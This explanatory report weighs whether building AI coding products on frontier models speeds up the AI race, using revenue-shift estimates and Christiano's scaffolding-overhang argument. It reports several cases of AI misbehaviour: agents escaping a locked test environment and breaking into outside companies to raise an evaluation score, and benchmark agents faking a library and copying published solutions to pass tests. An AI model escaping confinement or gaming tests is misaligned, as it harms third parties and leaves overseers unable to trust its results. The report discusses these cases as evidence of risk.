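# Building AI coding products on frontier models: weighing profit against speeding up the AI race

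## The choice, and why people disagree about it

An AI coding product is software that helps people write, change, test or review code and relies at least partly on an AI model to do so. Most companies that sell such products do not train the most capable models themselves. They pay a model supplier, a laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to use a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models available at the time) and build their own software around it. These laboratories are also competing to build more capable models sooner than their rivals, a competition known as the frontier race. Many people who work on AI, including some who run these laboratories, think models are becoming more capable faster than anyone can make them safe. So a company that builds on a frontier model can make good money, but making it may speed up a race that the company's own founders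 fear.

A software developer put the problem to an online forum in late 2024. They thought it would be fun to build a competitor to Cursor, Codebuff or Replit, three coding products of the day, and they saw easy improvements waiting for someone to make them. They also preferred not to destroy the world. They had already heard several considerations:

- Better software around today's models shows what those models can really do, which helps a laboratory notice when its own safety policy calls for stricter safeguards (if the policy is any good).
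- People can always find reasons to advance AI capabilities, and a coding tool isn't even a safety project, so the bar should be high.
- The software would be specific to programming, with features such as a record of which functions the model has already looked at, and wouldn't make a model better at learning in general or at acting alone for long periods.
- Anthropic encourages outsiders to build this kind of software, and a co-founder of the prediction market Manifold created Codebuff, which puzzled the developer, who would have expected both to oppose such work.

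The replies didn't settle the question. One person thought the tools would do net harm because they make it more profitable to train better models. Another was avoiding this work altogether because they suspected that the software around the model might be most of what separates current systems from superintelligent autonomous agents. The developer raised the possibility of a contract term forbidding customers to use the tool for machine-learning engineering.

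### What a coding product does

Suppose a user types that an invoice page shows the wrong month and asks for a fix. The request goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, context and instructions. The scaffold searches the user's files for code that looks relevant, then sends the model supplier a long message containing the request, the code, instructions for writing good tests and a list of tools the model may call. The supplier typically charges by the amount of text going in and coming out. The model replies with text, which may be a finished edit or a request to open another file or run the tests. In the second case, the scaffold does so, adds the result to the message and calls the model again. A hard task can take dozens of these rounds, and the product's maker pays for each one. At the end, the scaffold writes the edit into the files or shows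 the user the old and new lines side by side to accept or reject.

A coding product doesn't change the model it is built on. It can therefore affect later models only through what reaches a laboratory or the wider world: money, ideas about scaffolds, data, or the things customers build with it.

Five kinds of product matter for the decision, and they differ a good deal in which of those things they send back.

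- An editor is a program in which a developer writes code with the model's help. Cursor is the best-known example. Fortune (2025) described how it predicts the next lines from the existing code, writes whole functions and helps find errors.
- An agent, such as Codebuff, takes a whole task and works through many steps with little supervision.
- An app builder, such as Replit, also takes care of the machinery on which the finished program runs. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, drew the contrast with Cursor in an interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*: a Replit user mostly has to worry about ideas, while a team working in Cursor may need a back-end engineer to worry about things like file storage.
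- A code reviewer reads a change that a person or an agent proposes and points out faults before the change goes in.
- A supplier of RL environments builds simulated tasks with automatic graders, which a laboratory uses to train a model by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Its customer is usually the laboratory.

Companies move between these kinds, and one that starts by renting a model can end up training one. Cursor began as an editor and has since worked on coordinating very large numbers of agents. The programmer Simon Willison described on his blog an experiment in which thousands of them, working in parallel, built a web browser. He also quoted a March 2026 statement in which the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models confirmed that Cursor had made its Composer 2 model by training the openly released Kimi K2.5 further, with a large amount of reinforcement learning.

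### Dual use, and effects that nobody pays for

In this report, a feature is dual-use if it both helps paying customers and speeds up the AI race. Misuse, such as a criminal writing malware with a coding tool, is a separate problem. Better memory for long tasks is a clear example of dual use. An agent that can spend a day repairing an accounting system without losing track of the task can probably do the same with the software that trains the next model.

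In economics, an externality is an effect on outsiders that a product's price leaves out, such as factory smoke. A capability externality is a contribution to general AI capability that affects everyone but isn't included in the product's price. A customer who pays for faster debugging is charged the same subscription fee whether or not the sale also brings more capable models slightly closer. This contribution can be harmful or beneficial. If earlier AI is good for people on balance, the contribution is a benefit that the founder isn't paid for.

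People who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether coding products are harmful. In the forum discussion *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that almost all startups are good for the world, except a small set that bet on creating very powerful general AI or that speed up AI-driven research and development. Another participant had heard that any AI startup is bad because it draws investment into the field. A third first claimed that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to general frontier companies and allowed that narrow products with almost no chance of accelerating general AI were probably fine. Someone else listed the coding products Cursor and Replit as "neutral / debatable", along with the image generator Midjourney and the music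 generator Suno.

These are opinions, and nobody in the discussion measured anything. But grouping coding products with Midjourney and Suno seems hasty, because much of the work of building the next language model is writing code, which a song generator can't help with. Coding products are narrow by Habryka's general rule but may still fall under his exception.

### Is faster progress a harm at all?

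The argument against speeding up AI is that safety research, testing and legislation all take months or years, so if models improve faster, each has to cope with a more capable system with less preparation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. He thinks calls for a pause that year made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of strong ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot from them, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a speed-up caused by a product today does more harm than the same speed-up would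 have done three years ago.

The case against has two parts. The first accepts the risk but holds that the benefits of developing powerful AI sooner outweigh it. Amodei himself is drawn to this argument. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first.

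The other part holds that people overrate the risk, or that slowing down would make it worse. Improve the News, a news digest, presented the view that machine-learning systems have already disproved the premises of the doomsday case and that defenders need hands-on experience with new capabilities, but it gave no evidence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes a case that bears on the claim about defenders. When AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked the questions, so it turned to an open model. The case shows that restricting what defenders may ask can hinder them. It is weak evidence on whether the next generation of models should come sooner, since attackers would get that generation too.

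A rough calculation shows how different estimates of the risk of catastrophe can lead people to disagree about speeding up AI. Suppose that 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month, and that advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths once it arrived. Bringing it forward by a month would then save a million lives. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Counting only these lives, bringing AI forward by a month is worthwhile if it adds less than 1 in 8,000 to the chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 5% might think that two more years of preparation would reduce it by a tenth, to 4.5%, evenly over the 24 months. Each lost month would then add about 1 in 4,800, so the speed-up would do net harm. Someone who starts from 0.5% and agrees about everything else gets 1 in 48,000, and should want AI sooner.

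Readers can put in their own numbers. Giving weight to people not yet born lowers the threshold enormously, while assuming that AI would prevent every death raises it only fivefold. The length of the speed-up doesn't change the answer, because a product that brought advanced AI forward by only a minute would shrink both sides of the comparison in proportion. So a founder can't conclude that a small speed-up is harmless, only that something else, such as a good use of the profits, could more easily outweigh it.

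Most of the dispute is about what people expect AI to do, and when. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes sincere disagreement largely to different expectations about how fast AI will progress. After that, he attributes it to differences over how dangerous a given level of capability would be, what means of coordination exist, and how to weigh conflicting values.

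### The calls of 2026 to slow the pace

Some employees of the leading AI laboratories now share the critics' concern about speed. On July 28, 2026, they published a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, lists the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence as another signer. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, signed as well.

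The signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, who reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that it asks for preparation, not a change in the current pace. He also cites Andrew Trask's rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signers are a small minority, though many are senior, and signing commits them to little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants AI development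 to stop, complained that the wording was too soft for a technology that experts think might destroy civilisation.

The attack on Hugging Face had become public a week earlier. As Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

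Amodei went further in September. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI plays a growing part in building its own successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, while Donald Trump and the Chinese government rejected a slowdown.

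Amodei's company stands to gain from some of what he proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse and believes that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The American Conservative goes further and sees a cartel that would let established companies cut their spending without fear that a newcomer would overtake them. This self-interest is a good reason to distrust the remedy, but a weaker reason to dismiss the worry, which hundreds of employees at competing laboratories put their names to. Amodei also concedes in the November essay, against his company's interest, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A coding product that helps its supplier stay ahead contributes to that, though perhaps only a little.

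Neither document asks anything of companies that only build on models. The letter makes one request, to the US government. Amodei's three steps are for frontier companies and governments, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them the same way. His November essay discusses legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, again for frontier AI. These documents are about laboratories, so a founder who rents a model can't take the lack of a request as permission. Rules for frontier AI might one day cover a coding company that trains its own models, as Cursor has begun to do.

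That leaves the founder to estimate how much the product would speed up the race. The founder starts with the money the product sends to its supplier and the investment its success attracts, then considers whether the scaffold adds new capability or only brings forward gains that were already coming, what data and training tasks reach the laboratories, and which customers use the tool to build AI. The founder then subtracts whatever would happen anyway if they stayed out, and weighs the remainder against the good that the profits could do. The last steps are to check the plan against the rules other people have proposed for such companies, and to set limits that will hold under pressure from investors, suppliers and a possible buyer.

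## Money: what a product's spending and success add to the race

Suppose a coding product collects $5 million a year in subscriptions and pays $2 million of that to a single model supplier. Both numbers are assumptions, since coding companies rarely publish what they spend on models. In *AI Coding Startups Like Cursor Have Gotten Too Rich*, Anita Ramaswamy of The Information argued that most of these companies depend on suppliers that also sell competing coding tools, and that high costs and competition may leave them with weak profits.

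### Where a subscription dollar goes

The share that goes to the supplier depends on how people use the product. In *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Appenzeller and Li (2025) estimated the cost of a developer who sends 100,000 tokens (the word fragments suppliers use to measure text) with every request to Claude Opus 4.1, and who makes three requests an hour, seven hours a day, 200 days a year. At the time, that cost about $2.50 a request and $10,000 a year. A product would have to charge such a user more than $800 a month to cover the model. If it charged less, its investors would be paying the supplier. Someone who asks for an occasional fix costs very little, so 40% is a reasonable middle case, but a real product's share could be far higher or lower.

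It is easier to see what happens to the $2 million after that, because Anthropic opened its finances to the public in October 2026 before listing on the stock market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives enough detail to divide up a dollar of the company's revenue in the first half of the year:

- About 15 cents paid for the computing that served paying customers.
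- About 19 cents went on marketing and on fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude.
- At least 36 cents, by the magazine's estimate, paid for computing used in training, research and Anthropic's own work with Claude.
- Other costs took the remaining 30 cents and about four more, so the company made a small operating loss.

On these averages, about $730,000 of the product's $2 million pays for training, research and internal computing, or roughly 15 cents of every dollar its own customers spend. An extra sale could contribute more than the average, because it doesn't require Anthropic to hire another researcher or rent another office. If the product buys directly from Anthropic, without a reseller's fee, as much as 85 cents of each extra dollar it pays could be free for other uses. In 2025, only 12 cents were left after serving costs, so the same payment now supports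 much more research.

Coding brings in a large part of this revenue, though the exact share isn't public. Claude Code had a run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) above $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put the whole company's run rate at $14 billion that month, which makes Claude Code about 18% of the total. Coding's total share must be higher, since companies that make independent coding products also pay for Claude. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, also credits Claude Code with driving customers' spending as agents take on longer tasks.

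PitchBook (2026) and others also cite a figure of 54%, but for a different measure, Anthropic's share of the market for coding models among large companies. It comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* identifies as an investor in Anthropic.

### Turning the payment into time

A payment of $2 million looks tiny beside a laboratory's revenue, but "tiny" is hard to weigh against anything. It helps to convert it into time. If the supplier's revenue grows by a steady percentage each day, the payment lets it reach any given level slightly earlier than it otherwise would:

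**shift in days = ln(1 + s) ÷ g**

Here s is the product's payment divided by the supplier's revenue from everyone else, and g is the supplier's daily growth rate. The payment multiplies revenue by 1 + s. Growth alone would do the same in ln(1 + s) ÷ g days, so the payment puts the supplier that many days ahead. The growth rate g is ln(later revenue ÷ earlier revenue) ÷ the number of days between them, where ln is the natural logarithm.

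Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The natural logarithm of 65/9 is 1.98, which over 212 days is growth of 0.93% a day. A payment of $2 million is 0.003% of $65 billion. Dividing that share by the daily growth rate gives a shift of 0.0033 days, or about five minutes.

A product that paid $2 billion would shift the curve by about three days. That payment is four times Cursor's entire yearly revenue, which Appenzeller and Li put at $500 million in October 2025.

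Newer revenue figures change the answer less than one might expect, unless growth stays slow. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives a run rate of $71 billion on September 30 and $81 billion on October 31. The first row below compares the payments with $65 billion, and the other rows compare them with $81 billion.

| Growth assumed for the supplier | Daily growth | Shift from $2 million a year | Shift from $2 billion a year |
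|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion to $65 billion, January to July 2026 | 0.93% | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| $9 billion to $81 billion, January to October 2026 | 0.72% | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| $71 billion to $81 billion, October 2026 alone | 0.43% | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| $65 billion to $81 billion, August to October 2026 | 0.24% | 15 minutes | 10 days |
| Hypothetical growth of 50% a year | 0.11% | 32 minutes | 22 days |

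The shift is larger when the supplier is growing more slowly, because it would need longer to gain the same revenue without the product. A company growing by 1% a day makes up a missing 1% in one day, while a company growing by 0.1% a day needs about ten days.

If the product's payments stay at the same share of the supplier's revenue, the supplier is five minutes ahead of where it would have been this year, and next year it is still five minutes ahead rather than ten. If the payment stays at $2 million while the supplier grows, the lead shrinks towards nothing.

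A constant share is a fair assumption for a product that is doing well. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were now spending about $900, even counting those who left. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so the typical existing customer's share of it fell, but not by much.

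This result assumes that the payment raises the supplier's revenue but not its growth rate, which could be wrong. Extra money might fund a better model, which would attract more customers, whose payments would fund further improvements. At the extreme, a payment that adds 0.0025% to revenue would also raise the growth rate by the same proportion, and the lead would then grow by about 13 minutes every year. For the $2 billion product, it would grow by nine days a year. The real effect is probably smaller, because doubling a research budget doesn't usually double the speed of research, but this feedback is the best reason to doubt that the shift happens only once.

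Some customers are large enough that losing one would set a lab's revenue back by weeks. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that each of Anthropic's two largest customers supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. The filing doesn't name them, so it's unclear whether they are coding companies. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a profile that bdnews24 carried. At that pace, losing one of the two would have set revenue back by about 19 days. By 2026 no single customer supplied more than 10%.

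Most of these inputs are unaudited. The run rates are not accounting figures, and the $65 billion comes from one unnamed source. The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are also unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting its partners' share, which makes it look larger beside companies that report only what they keep. Using revenue after that subtraction would raise the product's share and lengthen the shift, but a $2 million payment would still produce a shift of minutes.

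### From revenue to better models

The formula measures how much earlier money reaches a laboratory. A new model will arrive earlier by the same amount only if a lack of money is delaying it, which was doubtful for Anthropic in late 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion of it. A laboratory with that much money doesn't delay a training run because it is short $2 million.

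Computing power was scarcer than cash. Anthropic says customers wanted more computing power than it had, and it uses the same machines for customers and for research. An extra request from a coding product could therefore take capacity from another customer or from training, or push Anthropic to rent more machines at short notice. Rijo reports that such rentals cost Anthropic $5 billion in the third quarter, at much higher prices than machines booked years ahead. A sale that relies on those rentals leaves less money for research than the 85 cents in the earlier calculation.

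The Indian Express reports that security concerns also led Anthropic to delay training a powerful new model, and an extra subscription can't shorten that kind of delay.

Revenue matters more over several years. Anthropic books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and by November 2026 it had committed to spending about $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, close to the company's run rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with customers who can leave at any time. If enough of them left, Anthropic would have to raise more money or book less capacity next time. So five minutes probably overstates a small product's effect on the next model. Its payments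 matter mainly because they add to the income that lets a laboratory keep ordering machines for the models after that.

### Investors and rivals

A coding product's success can also attract money that goes directly from investors to the laboratories. Investors who see developers paying for AI may conclude that better models will earn even more, and fund their development.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that Anthropic sold $81.3 billion in shares, with another $26 billion coming from business partners, and credits Claude Code in particular for the company's growth before the sale. The $107.3 billion total is more than six times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Investors valued the company at $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

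The deal raised about $1.32 for every dollar of Anthropic's run rate at the end of October. If investors valued all revenue equally, a product paying Anthropic $2 million a year would account for roughly $2.6 million of the sale. That is more than the product pays in a year, but the money comes only when Anthropic raises funds, and a small part of this sale went to existing shareholders. In a year with a large fundraising, including investment might therefore raise the estimate from five minutes to ten or fifteen, still far less than a week.

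A product that shows investors something new could speed up the AI race far more than its revenue suggests. People who worry about this often point to ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 was capable but hard to steer. OpenAI then trained models to follow instructions and put one behind a simple chat window. Much of the excitement that followed came from making the technology usable, and they argue that it drew people and capital into building larger models. If so, a small improvement in usability sped up the race disproportionately, and a much better coding tool might do the same.

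This argument applies better to the early coding products than to new ones. Appenzeller and Li report that investors valued Cursor at almost $10 billion within 15 months, and that Google spent $2.4 billion to hire the people behind Windsurf, another coding product. Investors learned something new from those deals. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded and nearly 12,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, investors would learn very little from one more successful editor. They would learn more from a product that made AI profitable in a new kind of work.

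Competition between coding products also puts pressure on the laboratories. If one product adopts a stronger model and customers notice, its rivals have to buy that model too or risk losing customers. Laboratories can then expect a better coding model to sell quickly. This fits Grandhi's finding that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models released in the previous six months. But some of the newer models also did the same work for less money, which gave customers another reason to switch. In 2025 Appenzeller and Li already thought buyers were starting to care less about which model was best and more about value for money. A coding product that competes on price or ease of use probably puts less pressure on the laboratories than one that advertises the newest model on release day.

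Less competition wouldn't necessarily slow progress. A company with the coding market to itself could charge more and spend the surplus on research, as the American telephone monopoly did at Bell Labs. If that company were a laboratory selling its own coding tool, it would keep the whole subscription dollar instead of 40 cents. But a company with no rival close behind would also be under less pressure to move quickly, and the Bell Labs example doesn't show that a monopoly in coding would invest as much.

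### Will models become commodities?

If customers couldn't tell one supplier's model from another's, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them. A coding product's payments would then leave little for research. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* collects several signs of movement in that direction:

- The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind closed ones.
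- Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5.
- Morningstar's data show the price of processing text falling by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents.
- On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

Yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, even though customers were sending a lot of work to cheaper models. The amount Anthropic keeps from each dollar after serving costs also rose from 12 cents to 85 cents, the opposite of what one would expect from a commodity business. Lower prices need not mean lower revenue, either. The Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

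Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had grown by well over 100%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products was nearing saturation, but the run rate then rose by $10 billion in October. Models may still become commodities, but a founder who relies on that to cancel the effect of the product's payments is counting on a change that hadn't happened to the leading supplier by late 2026.

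### Choosing a supplier

A founder can avoid most direct payments to the leading laboratories by building on an open-weight model. If the product runs the model on rented machines, the money goes to the hosting company and the chipmakers. A little may still reach the laboratories indirectly, because Google both rents out machines and runs a frontier laboratory, and Nvidia has invested in Anthropic.

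If the laboratory that made the open model had revenue of $1 billion, growing by 0.72% a day, paying it $2 million would bring its revenue forward by nearly seven hours, compared with five minutes for Anthropic. The smaller laboratory is behind, so this doesn't directly bring the most capable model closer, but it could narrow the gap and give the leaders a reason to hurry. Renting the same model from an independent host largely avoids this effect.

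A product can also divide its work between models. If an open-weight model could handle 70% of the requests at half the cost, the product would pay $600,000 to the leading supplier and $700,000 to run the open model, cutting its total bill from $2 million to $1.3 million. The shift in the leader's revenue would fall from five minutes to about a minute and a half. For a product paying $2 billion, it would fall from more than three days to about one. The savings would be smaller if the cheaper model needed several attempts at a task, and customers with the hardest work might leave.

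Some people oppose releasing open-weight models because nobody can recall a model after its release or make every user keep its safeguards. A coding product that runs an open-weight model already available to everyone adds little to that danger. It may also weaken the case for investing in the next frontier model, by showing that many customers can do their work without one.

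## Better scaffolds: new capability or gains that were coming anyway

A small product's payments help its supplier reach a given level of revenue only minutes sooner. An idea about scaffolds could speed up the AI race more, because a lab can copy it for free and use it in all of its own work. The size of the effect depends on whether the idea gives models an ability they would otherwise have lacked, or only gives them sooner an ability they would have gained anyway.

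### How a laboratory could copy a scaffold

In the earlier example, a user asks a coding product to fix an invoice page that shows the wrong month. Whoever builds the scaffold (researchers also call it a harness) has to decide how it handles each step of the job:

1. Finding files. The scaffold can search the project for words like "invoice" itself, or let the model type its own search commands.
2. Choosing context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation outgrows it, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, which is called compaction.
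3. Calling tools. Claude Code and the open-source scaffold OpenCode offer separate tools for reading, searching and editing. Another open-source scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line (bash), through which the model can do all three.
4. Running tests. The scaffold runs the project's tests and decides how much of the output the model sees.
5. Retrying. After a failed test, the scaffold decides how many more steps, or how much more time or money, the model may spend.

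Small choices in scaffold design can have large effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that when one model's replies ran past the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 task attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

A fix like that can be described in a sentence, and a laboratory can learn of it by reading open-source code, using the product or hiring someone who worked on it. If the laboratory also supplies the model, the product sends the laboratory its instructions and tool descriptions with every request, though a contract may restrict what the laboratory does with them. Product builders can learn from laboratories too, as when the scaffold of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

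The laboratory can then add the idea to its own coding tool, or train its next model to work that way. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, which a company that only rents the model can't do. There is some evidence that a model and its scaffold can become adapted to each other in this way. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 percentage points when switched to another.

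### Christiano's argument that the time comes back

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that better language-model agents (models that a scaffold allows to act over many steps) might do no net harm even if they speed up AI. His argument depends on the scaffolding overhang, the gap between what a model does with today's scaffolds and what it could do with much better ones. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he reasoned, easy improvements would pile up. Once agents became profitable, investors would quickly pay for all of them, at a time when the underlying models were more dangerous. Making some of the improvements early leaves fewer for later, so progress later is slower. The clawback is the part of today's speed-up that this later slowdown offsets.

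He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers could study real failures and governments would be paying attention. Measured in days at today's value, the sum is:

**net effect = −1 + clawback × value of a later day**

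His own guesses give −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the speed-up does neither harm nor good. Other guesses give quite different answers:

| Clawback | Later day worth 1 day now | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The speed-up breaks even when the clawback (the share of lost time that comes back later) equals 1 divided by the value of a later day, measured in earlier days. If a later day is worth two earlier days, at least half the lost time has to come back. If it is worth four, a quarter is enough.

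Christiano had a second reason, which the calculation doesn't include. He expected agents to divide a task into steps that people could read and judge. A team of weaker models working this way seemed safer to him than one stronger model whose reasoning nobody could follow, even if both could do the same work.

He tentatively guessed that improving agents is good on balance. But he said he would hesitate to speed them up for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone from trying, because researchers who simply want more capable AI would find the same improvements anyway. A founder can fairly cite him to argue that a better scaffold might be roughly harmless, but not that building one is safety work.

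### How the argument looks in 2026

The argument holds only if agents are underfunded, and coding agents no longer are. Claude Code alone had run-rate revenue above $2.5 billion in February 2026. Popular coding scaffolds now have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite.

Christiano explained in a footnote that the clawback, averaged over every kind of progress, has to be zero, because speeding up everything by a day just brings everything a day closer. It is above zero in neglected areas, which have the most room to grow later, and below zero in crowded ones. He thought software in general was probably above zero and improvements in computing hardware well below it. On that reasoning, a clawback between 0 and 0.2 seems more plausible for coding scaffolds today than 0.5, which puts the net effect between −1 and −0.6. No discount should apply to the product's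 payments to its supplier, because so much of that money is eventually spent on computing.

The value of a later day relative to a present one may also have changed. In 2023 Christiano was comparing a time of weak models with a future time of dangerous ones. Some of that future has arrived, with agents breaking into outside companies and AI lab employees asking for a way to control the pace of development. If a later day is now worth only one and a half present days, two-thirds of the time lost by speeding up now must be regained later to break even. But Christiano expected the value of a later day to double several more times, and a founder who still expects that can keep using his factor of two.

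Crowding favours the founder in one respect, because the more teams work on scaffolds, the sooner one of them would have had the same idea. Christiano pointed out that people independently discovered chain of thought (letting a model reason in words before it answers) several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it even earlier. So although a day of speed-up probably does more harm than it did in 2023, one founder is likely to cause much less than a day.

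Christiano's expectation about readable steps has held up less well. Oliver Habryka replied at the time that the quickest way to build capable agents was end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a lab rewards a model for finishing long tasks and lets it work out its own methods. He thought agents built this way would be hard to inspect. Christiano guessed such training would make a marginal difference at most, and offered to bet that written reasoning and tool use would matter more and more.

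Christiano was right about written reasoning and tools, but Habryka was closer on how agents would learn to use them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company trains its models to reason in private messages before they reply or call a tool. Cursor relied on reinforcement learning to train Composer 2. Engineers still divide some work between several agents, but most planning now happens inside a trained model, where outsiders often can't read it.

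Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that couldn't download a software library they needed, so they built a fake one and passed the tests with it. Before the team cut off internet access, a frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it appeared to have solved. When the team blocked the site that hosted those solutions, the model solved only 237 of the 351. These findings and the attack on Hugging Face greatly weaken the claim that agents are a safe way to build powerful AI merely because they work in visible steps.

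### What a better scaffold adds

If a large overhang remained, a better scaffold should make the same model solve many more tasks, and in 2024 it did. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, when it used SWE-agent, an early research scaffold that gave a model its own commands for working in a project's files. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports 38.8% for the same model in another scaffold, Agentless. The two results come from different teams, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but probably not all 15.6 points.

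Since then, most of the gain has come from models. In the survey, mini-SWE-agent, which its creators advertise as about 100 lines of code, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold, reached 77.6% with an Opus model of about the same generation.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then reran many of the same combinations unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

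They also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and its score was within one task of its score in the current version. That test used only the 45 hard tasks, too few to reliably reveal a difference of several points, but another study they cite found a similar result. With the model held fixed, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled the amount of text used.

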